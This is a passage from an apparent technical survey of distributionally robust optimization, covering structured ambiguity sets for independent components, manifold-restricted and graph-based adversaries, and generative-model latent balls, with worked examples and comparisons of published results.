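
Squared transport costs add up across components, so N draws from P lie within a total cost of Nρ of N draws from P̂. The ordinary bound, U(ρ), is the worst expected loss over the whole Wasserstein ball defined by that total cost, and it is never below S(ρ). If the loss is a sum h(x₁) + … + h(x_N), the two are equal, because the expected loss does not depend on how the components relate to each other, and dividing the total cost unevenly among them does not increase the worst expected loss.

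### What the unrestricted adversary gains

Suppose N = 2, the nominal distribution has all its mass at 0, and the loss is ½(x₁ − x₂)². For two independent draws from P, the expected loss is the variance of P. The variance is at most E[X²], which is at most ρ. A distribution with half its mass at √ρ and half at −√ρ attains this bound, so S(ρ) = ρ.

The unrestricted adversary has a total budget of 2ρ. Since ½(x₁ − x₂)² ≤ x₁² + x₂², with equality when x₂ = −x₁, the ordinary bound is U(ρ) = 2ρ. The adversary can reach it by choosing (√ρ, −√ρ) or (−√ρ, √ρ) with equal probability. Each component then has the same distribution as in the structured worst case, but the two components always have opposite signs, whereas independent draws would have the same sign half the time.

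In relative terms the excess can be unlimited. Let P̂ put half its mass at 1 and half at −1, and let the loss be −x₁x₂. For independent draws the expected loss is −(E[X])², which is never positive, and P̂ itself has mean zero. So S(ρ) = 0 for every ρ. For the ordinary bound, the dual formula gives

U(ρ) = inf over λ > ½ of { 2ρλ + 2λ/(4λ² − 1) }.

Both terms are positive and λ exceeds ½, so U(ρ) is always greater than ρ. At ρ = 0.25, U(ρ) = 1.10. The adversary moves the pair (1, −1) out to (1.65, −1.65) and (1, 1) in to (0.72, 0.72), and moves the other two pairs symmetrically. The components become negatively correlated because the pairs with opposite signs are now larger than the pairs with equal signs.

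### Permutations and extra copies

Nobody has a usable description of the structured set's convex hull, so Kharitenko and colleagues compute a sequence of upper bounds, each by solving an ordinary Wasserstein problem.

1. Average the loss over all N! orderings of its arguments. Independent draws from one distribution have the same joint distribution in any order, so S(ρ) does not change.
2. Pick a number M ≥ N and add M − N further draws that the loss ignores. (M counts copies here and is not the family.) S(ρ) still does not change.
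3. Average again, this time over every way of choosing which N of the M draws enter the loss, and in which order.
4. Solve the ordinary Wasserstein problem for this averaged loss, with M independent draws from P̂ as the centre and a total budget of Mρ.
5. Increase M and repeat. Every result is a valid upper bound on S(ρ), and the bound never rises as M grows.

Averaging over orderings can already lower the bound considerably if the loss treats its arguments differently. With the same P̂ on ±1, consider the loss −2x₁² − 2x₁x₂ at ρ = 0.25. The structured adversary pulls both atoms halfway to zero, which gives an expected loss of −0.5. The ordinary bound is about 0.40. The averaged loss is −(x₁ + x₂)², which is never positive, and its ordinary bound is −0.17. Averaging is equivalent to restricting the adversary to *exchangeable* distributions in the ball, which are those unchanged by swapping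 the components. Kharitenko and colleagues also prove that no unequal weighting of the orderings gives a smaller bound than the plain average.

The losses ½(x₁ − x₂)² and −x₁x₂ are already symmetric, so averaging alone leaves them unchanged. Adding copies does help, because it limits how negatively correlated the adversary can make the variables. If M exchangeable variables each have variance σ² and pairwise covariance c, their sum has variance Mσ² + M(M − 1)c. This cannot be negative, so their pairwise correlation is at least −1/(M − 1), which is −1 for two variables and −1/2 for three.

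For the loss −x₁x₂ the calculation is short. The average of −x_i·x_j over all pairs of different draws is

[Σx_i² − (Σx_i)²] / (M(M − 1)) ≤ Σx_i² / (M(M − 1)).

Under the nominal distribution, Σx_i² equals M. The adversary can move the M draws by a root-mean-square distance of at most √(Mρ), so by the triangle inequality E[Σx_i²] is at most M(√ρ + 1)². The bound with M copies is therefore at most

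(√ρ + 1)²/(M − 1),

which goes to the correct value, zero. A similar calculation for ½(x₁ − x₂)² gives exactly ρM/(M − 1), which goes to ρ. The table shows the results at ρ = 0.25.

| Copies M | Bound for ½(x₁ − x₂)² | Bound for −x₁x₂ | (√ρ + 1)²/(M − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 1.101 | 2.250 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.674 | 1.125 |
| 10 | 0.278 | 0.208 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 0.253 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Structured value | 0.250 | 0 | |

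### What remains in the limit

With infinitely many copies, the adversary chooses an infinite exchangeable sequence. By de Finetti's theorem, every such sequence is a mixture of independent and identically distributed sequences, so we can generate it by drawing a distribution P at random and then drawing every term independently from P. Two variables in the sequence can be positively correlated, because both depend on the same random P, but they cannot be negatively correlated.

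Kharitenko and colleagues show that in this limit the transport budget applies only on average. The limiting relaxation contains the mixtures in which the average cost from P̂ is at most ρ, whereas the closed convex hull of the structured set contains those in which every P lies within cost ρ of P̂. Under the relaxation, an adversary can therefore put most of the weight on P̂ itself and a little on a distribution far outside the ball.

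As with the restricted dual, the limiting value as a function of the budget ρ is the lowest concave curve on or above S(ρ), so the gap closes at every budget exactly when S is concave. In the examples so far, S(ρ) was ρ, 0 and −2(1 − √ρ)² (for ρ up to 1, and 0 after that), all concave.

Kharitenko and colleagues leave open whether a gap can remain when the ordinary bound is finite. An example with joint failures shows that it can. Suppose two components each fail when their load reaches 1, the nominal load is 0, and the loss is 1 if both fail and 0 otherwise. With ρ = 0.1, the structured adversary can make each component fail with probability 0.1, so both fail with probability 0.01. A mixture can instead set every load to 1 with probability 0.1 and leave every load at 0 otherwise. Its average cost per component is also 0.1, but both components now fail with probability 0.1. This mixture is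 available for any number of copies, so every relaxation gives at least 0.1, ten times the structured value. The ordinary bound is also 0.1, so averaging and copying do not improve it.

The bound is infinite in their example of a gap, where all the nominal mass is at 0 and the loss is x₁x₂². The structured value is ρ^(3/2), but a mixture that sets every component to a large number t with probability ρ/t², and to 0 otherwise, stays within the budget and has an expected loss of ρt, which grows without limit as t increases. When both components equal t, the loss is t³, while the squared transport cost grows only as t². Independence prevents the components from moving together, so the structured value remains finite.

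### When the gap closes

Kharitenko and colleagues prove two sufficient conditions for the relaxation to reach S(ρ). Both concern the loss directly, so checking them doesn't require knowing S(ρ). For the finite-M bounds to converge to S(ρ), both also require the loss to grow more slowly than the transport cost.

The adversary gains nothing from mixing if the loss is concave in the data and the transport cost is convex in the destination, as any power p ≥ 1 of a norm distance is. In the simplest case, each P in the mixture comes from moving every nominal point z to some destination T_P(z). Averaging these maps over the mixture gives a single map T̄. Because the transport cost is convex, the cost of T̄ is at most the average cost of the maps, so the distribution it produces lies in the ball. Because the loss is concave, its expected value under this distribution is at least its expected value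 under the mixture.

The other condition is that the symmetrised loss is *conditionally negative definite* in any two of its arguments. For a loss of two arguments, this means that Σγ_iγ_jℓ(x_i, x_j) ≤ 0 for any points x_i and any weights γ_i that add up to zero. For both −x₁x₂ and ½(x₁ − x₂)², the sum is −(Σγ_ix_i)², which is never positive. Under this condition the expected loss is a concave function of P, so replacing a mixture by its average distribution, which averages probabilities instead of positions, cannot lower the expected loss. Kharitenko and colleagues note that the condition can be hard to verify in practice, and they leave the gap for convex losses to future work.

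They prove that if the loss is convex in the model parameters θ and concave in the data, then under some regularity conditions the models that minimise the relaxed bounds converge to ones that minimise the structured robust loss as the number of copies grows. The structured loss may not fall steadily along the way. In their numerical example, some models trained with more copies had a higher structured loss than models trained with fewer. But each relaxed bound is an upper bound on the structured loss for any loss function, so a modeller who needs the structured loss to stay below a threshold can stop adding copies as soon as one of the bounds is below it.

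The obstacle is the size of the problem, because M draws from a P̂ with k atoms have k^M possible outcomes. Grouping outcomes that differ only in their order helps a lot when k is small. Two atoms and 50 draws give only 51 groups, but 50 atoms and ten draws still give about 63 billion. For concave, piecewise linear losses, Kharitenko and colleagues derive an explicit convex program whose size grows like M^(N+k), which they acknowledge is practical only for small N and k. In a test with two atoms and two components, they confirm that the bound falls as M grows, levelling off by M = 50 well below the ordinary bound.

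### Independent components with different distributions

Independent components often have different distributions. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give each component its own nominal distribution and its own transport budget. Their *Wasserstein hyperrectangle* contains every product distribution P₁ ⊗ … ⊗ P_N, where ⊗ means that the components are independent, such that each P_k is within its budget of its nominal distribution. This set is not convex, so they also define a larger, convex one. The *multi-transport hyperrectangle* contains every distribution that a single transport plan can reach from the product of the nominal distributions while staying within each component's budget. It includes distributions with dependent components, but its product distributions are exactly those in the Wasserstein hyperrectangle.

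Dropping the requirement that the components be identically distributed can greatly increase the worst-case loss. In the example with loss ½(x₁ − x₂)², the adversary can fix x₁ at √ρ and x₂ at −√ρ. This is allowed because constants are independent, and the loss is again 2ρ. The table compares the sets for three of the losses above, with the same budget for each component.

| Loss | Budget ρ | Independent and identical | Wasserstein hyperrectangle | Multi-transport hyperrectangle | Ordinary ball |
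|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½(x₁ − x₂)² | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −x₁x₂ | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Both components fail | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last two columns agree because the losses and the centres are symmetric. An unrestricted adversary then has no reason to use more of its budget on one component than on another, so separate budgets do not constrain it. Separate budgets do matter if the loss depends more heavily on one component. Kharitenko and colleagues prove that for identical centres and budgets, the bound from averaging over orderings is never higher than the multi-transport bound. However, the multi-transport bound avoids the averaging, which requires a lot of computation when N is large.

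The Wasserstein hyperrectangle gives the exact answer for joint failure, which none of the relaxations with extra copies did. Chaouach and colleagues prove strong duality over this set for losses that are sums of one function per component, or products of one nonnegative function per component. Under independence the expectation of a product is the product of the expectations, so the problem splits into N ordinary Wasserstein problems. Here each has the value 0.1, so the product is 0.01. For other losses they have no such result and use the multi-transport set instead. Its dual formula holds for any upper semicontinuous loss with a finite average under the centre. It differs from the ordinary one only in having a separate multiplier λ_k for each component, applied to the pth power of the distance that component moves.

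### Faster shrinkage with data

Independence also improves the centre of the set. A sample of n records gives n observed values of each component, and under independence any value of one component could have occurred with any value of another. Chaouach and colleagues therefore centre their sets on the product of the N components' empirical distributions, which has n^N atoms instead of n. For example, six records of two components give 36 atoms.

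The ambiguity set contains the true distribution if each component's ball contains that component's true distribution. The errors in different components are independent, so the confidence levels multiply, and ten components at 99.5 per cent each give 95 per cent overall. The radius then shrinks at the rate n^(−1/d_max), where d_max is the dimension of the largest component, instead of n^(−1/d) for the whole vector. The theorem assumes bounded data and components of dimension at least 2p + 1. For twelve dimensions in four independent blocks of three, with W1, n = 10,000 and all constants set to one, the radius is 0.05 instead of 0.46. The true constant grows with the number of blocks, so the advantage is smaller than this at moderate sample sizes.

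If the components are also identically distributed, the modeller can pool all nN observed values to estimate the single distribution P. Chaouach and colleagues do not require identical distributions, and their method allows components to be measured at different times or different numbers of times.

One test of the multi-transport set places a recharging station for two drones that move independently. The loss is the sum of the squared distances from the station to the drones, counted only when both are inside the recharging area, where each drone spends a tenth of its time. With 50 joint records and 30 repetitions, 60 per cent of the locations chosen with the multi-transport set were within 0.3 of the best one, compared with 13 per cent for an ordinary ball around the raw sample.

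Much of this difference probably comes from the centre. Both drones are in the area one time in a hundred, so about six in ten samples of 50 records contain no such case. Recombining the records gives 2,500 pairs, of which around 25 have both drones in the area. The experiment does not include a ball around the recombined sample, which would have shown how much the separate budgets add.

### Solving the hyperrectangle problem

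The dual formula still contains a maximisation at every atom. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2025), in *Tractable reformulations of DRO problems over structured optimal transport ambiguity sets*, remove this maximisation for several common losses. With W1 and a loss that is the maximum of finitely many concave functions, they obtain a finite convex program much like the one for an ordinary ball, except that each component has its own multiplier. Quadratic losses with W2 give a semidefinite program, which standard solvers handle. They also compute the worst-case probability that the data fall inside or outside a union of polyhedra, which covers many definitions of a safe operating region, and treat constraints that must hold with a given probability.

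These programs have at least one variable for each atom of the centre, and 50 records of four components give 6.25 million atoms. Chaouach and colleagues therefore cluster the atoms and use a smaller set of representative points. Clustering moves the centre, so the budgets may have to grow to keep the same coverage, which would lose some of the tightness that independence provided.

Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the same duality theorem but do not use independence. They divide the space of data points into regions and give each region its own budget for the mass that starts there, so the adversary cannot use the whole budget in the one region that affects the loss. In 100 simulated trials, each using 100 records to choose sites for two fire stations, their sets led to a lower true cost than a Wasserstein ball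 in 93 per cent of trials for one station and 68 per cent for the other. They set the budgets by simulating from a known class of distributions that contained the true one, and they have no finite-sample coverage theorem yet. The hyperrectangles have such a theorem because independence reduces coverage of the whole vector to coverage of each component, and dividing the data space into regions does not allow a similar reduction.

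## Distributions supported on a data manifold

Neighbouring pixels in an image tend to be similar, so independence is a poor assumption for images. A more common assumption is that images lie on or near a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. An adversary restricted to this surface can still choose any distribution on the surface, but every data point it produces should look like a real image.

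### Evidence for a low-dimensional surface

Suppose somebody photographs a sculpture of a face from different positions under a movable lamp. A greyscale photograph of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 4,096 numbers, but two numbers for the camera's position and one for the lighting determine the picture. As these three vary, the photographs trace out a three-dimensional surface in a space of 4,096 dimensions. According to the *manifold hypothesis*, natural images in general also lie roughly on a surface of much lower dimension than the space of pixels.

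*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports eight estimates of the dimension of a set of 698 such photographs. Six lie between 3.5 and 5.9, and the other two are 10 and 26. For 6,742 handwritten copies of the digit 1, with 784 pixels each, the estimates range from 8 to 85. These are all far below the number of pixels, but the methods don't agree on the dimension of the surface, let alone where it lies. *3L-D* (2026), which presents a dataset of low-light photographs, notes that such estimators are sensitive to noise and tend to underestimate in high dimensions, and that different classes of image may lie on separate surfaces. The apparent dimension also depends on the scale, as *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) explains for particle collision data. For example, a thread looks one-dimensional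 from a distance and three-dimensional from close up.

If the surface exists, keeping the adversary on it rules out most of the directions a data point could move in. At small radii, the slope of the robust loss is the root mean square of the part of the gradient that lies along the surface. If the gradient is unrelated to the surface, each of the 4,096 directions carries an equal share of its squared length on average. The surface's three directions then carry 3/4,096 of it, and the slope falls to √(3/4,096), or 2.7 per cent, of its unrestricted value. A trained network's gradient is probably related to the surface, so the actual reduction could be much smaller.

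### Straight lines and arcs on a circle

When the adversary is restricted to a surface, the distance that mass travels can be measured in a straight line or along the surface. On a circle of radius 1, two points separated by an angle φ (in radians) are 2·sin(φ/2) apart in a straight line and φ apart along the circle. At φ = 0.5 these distances are 0.495 and 0.5, so the choice hardly matters for short moves. For opposite points they are 2 and 3.14.

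Suppose the nominal distribution puts all its mass at (1, 0) and the ball has radius 0.5. The table gives the robust loss when the adversary can move mass anywhere in the plane, when it must keep the mass on the circle and distance is measured in a straight line, and when it must keep the mass on the circle and distance is measured along the arc.

| Loss | Whole plane | Circle, straight-line distance | Circle, arc distance |
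|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| y | 0.500 | 0.484 | 0.479 |
| 1 if x ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.101 |
| 1 if x ≤ −1, otherwise 0 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.025 |

The loss x² + y² equals 1 everywhere on the circle, so an adversary on the circle can't raise it. The loss y rises fastest along the circle, so the restriction barely lowers the worst-case loss. For the loss that switches on at x ≤ 0, the nearest failing point in the plane is the centre of the circle, at distance 1. On the circle it is (0, 1), at a squared distance of 2 in a straight line or (π/2)² = 2.47 along the arc, so the adversary can move a share 0.25/2 or 0.25/2.47 of the mass there. In the last row, the nearest failing point is already on the circle, so only measuring distance along the arc lowers the worst-case loss.

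An arc is never shorter than the straight line between its ends, so the arc ball lies inside the straight-line ball on the circle. On a full circle the arc is at most π/2 times as long. But if a small gap opens in the circle, leaving two ends 0.1 apart, the arc between them is about 6.2 long, and its squared length is almost 4,000 times that of the straight line. Treating the two ends as very different kinds of data is sensible if data change gradually, as when a sculpture turns, but too optimistic if they can jump across the gap.

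### The geodesic Wasserstein ball and its dual

The shortest path between two points on a surface is a *geodesic*, and its length is the geodesic distance d. Huang and Ding (2025), in *An Effective Manifold-Based Optimization Method for Distributionally Robust Classification*, use d² as the transport cost. Their *geodesic Wasserstein ball* contains every distribution on the surface whose Wasserstein distance from the training sample, under this cost, is at most ρ. They argue that d reflects the meaning of images better than straight-line distance does, giving the example of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 that are close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. The example comes from a three-dimensional visualisation that does not preserve distances exactly, so it is weak evidence about the original images.

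For a surface S, the dual formula becomes

L_S(ρ) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ² + E_P̂[ sup over z in S of ( ℓ(z) − λ·d(z, X)² ) ] }.

Duality still holds because the manifold can replace the whole data space. Gao and Kleywegt prove their theorem for general metric spaces, which include any complete manifold with its geodesic distance. *A Short and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* allows any transport cost, including squared geodesic distance.

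The third row of the table gives a quick check. At λ = 4/π² ≈ 0.405, moving from (1, 0) to (0, 1) raises the loss by 1 and incurs a penalty of exactly 1. The inner supremum is zero, so the formula gives 0.405 × 0.25 = 0.101, as before.

The formula requires the training points to be on the surface, because d is undefined elsewhere. Huang and Ding initially assume only that images lie near the surface, so the exact result already fails when the images are noisy. The larger difficulty is that nobody has an equation for the surface of natural images, which makes it hard to search for the inner supremum.

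### Estimating tangent directions

Gradient ascent on the loss can stay on a surface using only the *tangent space* at the current point, meaning the directions that run along the surface there. Huang and Ding estimate it from the *encoder*, the part of the classifier that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers called features. They train the encoder with two opposing terms.

One is a *contrastive loss*, which is lower when the encoder gives similar features to two random alterations of the same image, such as a crop and a rotation, and different features to different images. The opposing term penalises the squared entries of the encoder's *Jacobian*, the matrix of rates at which each feature changes with each pixel. This penalty reduces the encoder's response to all pixel changes, while the contrastive loss preserves its response to changes that distinguish images. Huang and Ding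 argue that the directions in which the encoder still responds strongly should therefore run along the surface.

A singular value decomposition of the Jacobian finds these directions. Each of the resulting perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in pixel space has a singular value σ_i, which measures how strongly the features respond to a change in that direction. The method keeps the directions with σ_i ≥ τ, where τ is a chosen threshold. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, the top five directions account for over 95 per cent of the sum of the singular values.

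In a two-dimensional test with noisy points around a parabola, points restricted to the estimated directions stayed close to the curve as they moved, whereas unrestricted points moved straight off it. For images there is no known surface to compare with, and the evidence is mostly visual.

The estimate also deliberately leaves out some real tangent directions. A slightly rotated photograph is realistic, but the contrastive loss trains the encoder to ignore rotation, so the adversary can't rotate an image. The remaining directions turn one image into a different one. The adversary moves an image without changing its label, so with a large radius the network would learn to classify a picture of a 5 as a 1.

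### Searching along the surface

For each training image x, Huang and Ding look for the worst replacement as follows.

1. Start at x, with a path length of zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and project it onto the directions kept at the current point.
3. Add a pull back towards x, with a strength of 2λ times the path length so far.
4. Take a short step in the resulting direction and add its length to the path length.
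5. Repeat from step 2 until the image settles, then update the network on the result.

The path length approximates the geodesic distance, which would take a lot of computation to find. On the circle, a search that moves steadily from angle 0 to angle 1 has a path length of 1, which equals the geodesic distance. If it overshoots to 1.2 and comes back, the path length is 1.4, and the squared distance is computed as 1.96 instead of 1. A path along the surface is never shorter than the geodesic, so any error makes the penalty too large. The adversary then stops too soon, and the penalised worst-case loss comes out too low.

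The steps are straight lines in pixel space, so they drift off a curved surface, but short steps keep the drift small. For example, ten steps of 0.1 around the unit circle, each at right angles to the radius, end √1.1 ≈ 1.05 from the centre. A hundred steps of 0.01 cover the same length and end 1.005 from the centre.

Huang and Ding, like Sinha and colleagues, work with the penalty λ instead of solving for a fixed radius. In their experiments, they raise λ during training when the average distance moved exceeds a target and lower it when the distance falls short.

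### What the guarantee assumes

Huang and Ding prove that using path length instead of geodesic distance does limited damage. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most c per unit of distance along the surface, and let λ be greater than c. Write κ = (λ + c)/(λ − c). Then the network that is optimal under the path-length approximation has a penalised worst-case loss of at most

κ²·(√κ + √(κ − 1))⁴

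times the smallest achievable. At λ = 17c this factor is 5.1. At λ = 2c it is about 880, which is too large to mean much. A very large λ brings the factor close to 1, but then the adversary hardly moves, so the theorem is strongest where the method offers the least protection. It also concerns the best possible network under the approximation, which gradient descent on a neural network may not find.

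The proof treats the penalised loss as strongly concave over the whole surface, meaning that it bends downwards everywhere and has a single peak. No function does this on a circle, because its slope would keep falling and could not return to its starting value after a full turn. Yet the circle satisfies the stated assumptions, which require only a complete surface and a smooth loss. The argument is still reasonable for short moves, and a large enough λ keeps the moves short.

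A separate theorem covers the projection onto estimated directions. It assumes that every direction the method keeps is tangent to the surface, which is what the training is supposed to achieve.

### When the network estimates its own surface

The proof of the projection theorem reveals a problem with the estimated surface. The loss depends on an image only through its features, so by the chain rule the loss's gradient is a combination of the Jacobian's directions v_i. If the loss changes by at most K per unit change in the features, dropping every direction with a singular value below τ removes a component of length at most Kτ. Huang and Ding combine this bound with their assumption about tangent directions to show that the projected gradient is within Kτ of the true gradient along the surface.

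But the calculation also shows, without any assumption about the surface, that the projected gradient is within Kτ of the unrestricted gradient. So if τ is small enough to make the theorem useful, the projection barely changes the direction of the adversary's perturbation. Any tendency to stay near the surface must come mainly from the encoder, which the Jacobian penalty has made insensitive to most other directions.

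Errors in the encoder therefore become errors in the adversary. If the network relies on a faint pixel pattern that never varies in real images, its features respond strongly to that pattern, so the method counts it as a tangent direction. The robust loss is then too high, though training against such perturbations may stop the network from relying on the pattern. If the network instead ignores a real kind of variation, such as a change of background, the method drops that direction. Small changes of that kind barely affect the features and so do little harm, but a large change may still cause mistakes that the robust loss does not account for.

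Small errors in the estimated direction matter most when the loss is much steeper across the surface than along it. In the earlier example, where the gradient is unrelated to a three-dimensional surface, the gradient's component across the surface is about 37 times as long as its component along it. If the loss rises at a rate of 1 along the surface and 37 across it, and the estimated direction tilts ten degrees towards the steep side, the adversary can raise the loss at a rate of cos 10° + 37·sin 10° ≈ 7.4 instead of 1.

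Letting the surface depend on the network also undermines the coverage argument, which required the same ambiguity set for every model. Because each network now has its own set, a lower robust loss may mean that the network is safer, or only that its set is more restrictive.

### Accuracy on images

Huang and Ding tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes), Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) and a set of breast ultrasound scans. Their baselines include the Wasserstein method of Sinha and colleagues, a later Wasserstein method called Uni-DR, and two standard forms of adversarial training. These are TRADES and training on projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, which alter pixels step by step within a bound. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly without an attack ("clean") and under a PGD attack, with a bound of 0.03 for CIFAR-10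 and 0.01 for the other two datasets in the table.

| Test | Sinha and colleagues | TRADES | PGD training | Uni-DR | Huang and Ding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 83.1 | 87.5 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 39.4 | 45.4 | 44.8 | 47.7 | 48.3 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 66.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 69.6 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 41.4 | 44.6 | 42.6 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, clean | 28.5 | 39.5 | 40.2 | – | 43.8 |
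| Tiny-ImageNet, PGD | 8.4 | 14.8 | 15.3 | – | 17.6 |

The new method leads in every row, but under attack its lead over the best baseline is only about one to two points. In a second comparison, where training stopped once accuracy levelled off, Uni-DR scored slightly higher on Tiny-ImageNet under attack, at 14.9 against 14.8. On the ultrasound scans, the new method scored 81.7 on clean images and 69.5 under attack, against 78.3 and 68.5 for Uni-DR. The new method took about 1.5 times as long to train as the method of Sinha and colleagues, or 1.1 times with early stopping.

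On CIFAR-100, the new method's accuracy is higher under AutoAttack (47.5) than under PGD (46.4). This looks odd because AutoAttack combines several attacks, including stronger versions of PGD, and normally gives a lower accuracy. At least one of the attacks may not have run at full strength.

On Tiny-ImageNet, halving the radius from 0.01 to 0.005 raised clean accuracy from 43.8 to 55.4 and lowered accuracy under PGD only from 17.6 to 15.2. So even when the distributions are restricted to the data manifold, a ball can be large enough to lower clean accuracy substantially.

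Huang and Ding also tested their method on two shifts other than attacks. When they added random Gaussian noise to the images, its accuracy held up better than that of four baselines on all four datasets. They also trained on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. Adding their method to a standard scheme that weights rare classes more heavily raised accuracy from 70.5 to 74.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 34.0 to 46.7 per cent on CIFAR-100. DRO-LT, a robust method designed for such imbalance, scored 73.7 and 45.4 per cent. When the imbalance was only tenfold, DRO-LT was slightly better on both datasets.

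None of this shows how much restricting the adversary to the surface helps. The published ablation removes the adversary but keeps the contrastive loss and the Jacobian penalty. Accuracy under PGD then falls from 48.3% to 43.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.4% to 24.7% on CIFAR-100, so the adversary is useful. But even without the adversary, the 43.3% on CIFAR-10 is better than the 39.4% that the method of Sinha and colleagues achieves with one, so a good part of the improvement over that method on CIFAR-10 may come from the extra training terms. The missing comparison would keep those terms and let the adversary move freely in pixel space. The chain-rule argument suggests that the results might be similar.

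### Moving probability along a graph of data points

An earlier method avoids estimating the surface with the network. Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry*, published in 2022, join each training point to its k nearest neighbours before training begins. The adversary may then change only the weights p_i of the training points, and it must move weight along the edges of this graph. For a fixed model it solves

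sup over p of { Σ p_i·ℓ(x_i) − γ·Σ p_i·log p_i },

subject to a limit on the graph's own version of the Wasserstein distance. The second term, with a small γ, rewards an even spread of weight. The distance is the least energy needed to carry weight from one allocation to another in a unit of time, where weight moving faster along an edge uses more energy. There is no formula for it, so Liu and colleagues simulate a flow that follows the steepest ascent and stop it after a set time instead of at a set radius. They prove that the gap to the true worst case, for whatever distance the flow has covered, shrinks exponentially with time.

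If γ is zero, weight flows from a point to a neighbour with a higher loss at a rate proportional to the first point's weight, the strength of the edge and the difference in loss. For example, if an edge of strength 1 joins two points with losses 1 and 3, the weight of the first point decreases at a relative rate of 2 and has fallen by 63 per cent after half a unit of time. Weight can reach a point only through its neighbours, so a mislabelled point with a very high loss can't draw weight from all over the dataset at once.

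With no limit on distance, this protection disappears. Liu and colleagues show that for a complete graph, where every pair of points is joined, the worst case is the same as for a Kullback–Leibler ball, with p_i proportional to exp(ℓ(x_i)/γ). The same is true of any connected graph, since weight can eventually reach every point. If the graph is disconnected, each component keeps its total weight, so the adversary can't make a rare group more common when that group forms its own component. As γ grows, all weights become equal and the method reduces to ordinary training. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the method resembles a Wasserstein ball restricted to the support of the data when γ = 0, the graph is complete with edges that reflect distance, and the data is unlimited.

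Their experiments test shifts in the make-up of the data. In a simulated regression with 10,000 points, a misleading feature rises with the target in 95 per cent of the data and falls with it in the rest, and the test data contain only a stronger version of the minority pattern. A simulated classification task mixes ten underlying features, five of them misleading, into 300 observed ones, and the test data reverse the misleading link. In Coloured MNIST, the misleading feature is the colour of handwritten digits, and the test data again reverse the link. The radar task measures accuracy on the harder of two classes.

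| Test | Ordinary training | Wasserstein ball | Kullback–Leibler | χ² | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, error | 0.888 | 0.890 | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.496 |
| Regression with 20 wrong labels, error | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.861 | 0.845 | 0.550 |
| 300 features, accuracy | 15.3% | 15.9% | 34.0% | 64.4% | 76.7% |
| Coloured MNIST, accuracy | 11.6% | 33.5% | 28.7% | 42.0% | 69.6% |
| Radar, harder class, accuracy | 48.1% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 51.9% | 74.1% |

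The graph method does far better than the others on these shifts, but the majority's error in the first regression rises from 0.339 to 0.493. Twenty wrong labels among 10,000 remove most of the divergence methods' advantage over ordinary training but harm the graph method much less. The follow-up paper *Geometry-Calibrated DRO* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies excessive attention to noisy samples as a probable root cause of over-pessimism in robust training generally.

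The graph adversary only reweights the training points, as a Kullback–Leibler adversary around a sample does, so the method does not directly protect against new kinds of image.

The graph can also be wrong. The error on the shifted regression data is about 0.50 with k = 5 or 20, but rises to 0.68 with k = 100, because too many edges join the majority to the minority for the graph to separate them. However, this mistake does not depend on the network or change during training, so a modeller can inspect the graph and try other values of k before relying on the robust loss.

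## Distributions produced by a generative model

A generative model is a natural source of distributions for the adversary because it can produce new data points, while the graph method can only reweight existing training points. The model, or *generator*, draws a short random vector z, usually from a standard Gaussian, and uses a neural network with parameters θ to turn it into a data point F(z). The vector z is the *latent code* of that data point.

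The adversary can change either the distribution of the codes or the network parameters θ, keeping the other fixed. The resulting families can be very different. If F(z) = a + bz and z is Gaussian, adjusting a and b produces only Gaussians, whereas changing the distribution of z produces every distribution on the line. For images, a fixed network restricts the adversary to images that the network can generate, much as a data manifold does, but allows any distribution over them.

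A neural network used only to compute the worst case does not restrict the ambiguity set. *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses one to find a continuous worst-case distribution in an ordinary Wasserstein ball. The transport map of Cheng and colleagues has the same purpose. Their convergence theorem allows the map to be any function and does not account for the network. The theorem applies to both weak and strong penalties, but it guarantees convergence only to a stationary point, which may not be the worst case.

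### A Wasserstein ball of latent codes

*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) presents DRAGEN, a method for training robots to cope with unfamiliar surroundings. DRAGEN uses an autoencoder. The encoder turns each training environment (for example, an object to grasp) into a code, and the decoder F turns codes back into environments. The adversary may choose any distribution of codes within W1 distance ρ of the training codes.

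A latent radius translates into a data-space radius if the decoder is Lipschitz, meaning that ‖F(z) − F(z′)‖ ≤ K‖z − z′‖ for some constant K. Take the cheapest coupling (Z₀, Z) of the training codes with the adversary's codes. Decoding both gives a coupling of the two data distributions, and no pair is more than K times as far apart as before. So

W(F(Z), F(Z₀)) ≤ Kρ,

for W1 and W2 alike. The decoded training codes are only reconstructions of the training data. If they miss the originals by r on average (in root mean square for W2), the triangle inequality puts the adversary's distribution within r + Kρ of the training sample. With r = 0.3, K = 4 and ρ = 0.5, that is 2.3.

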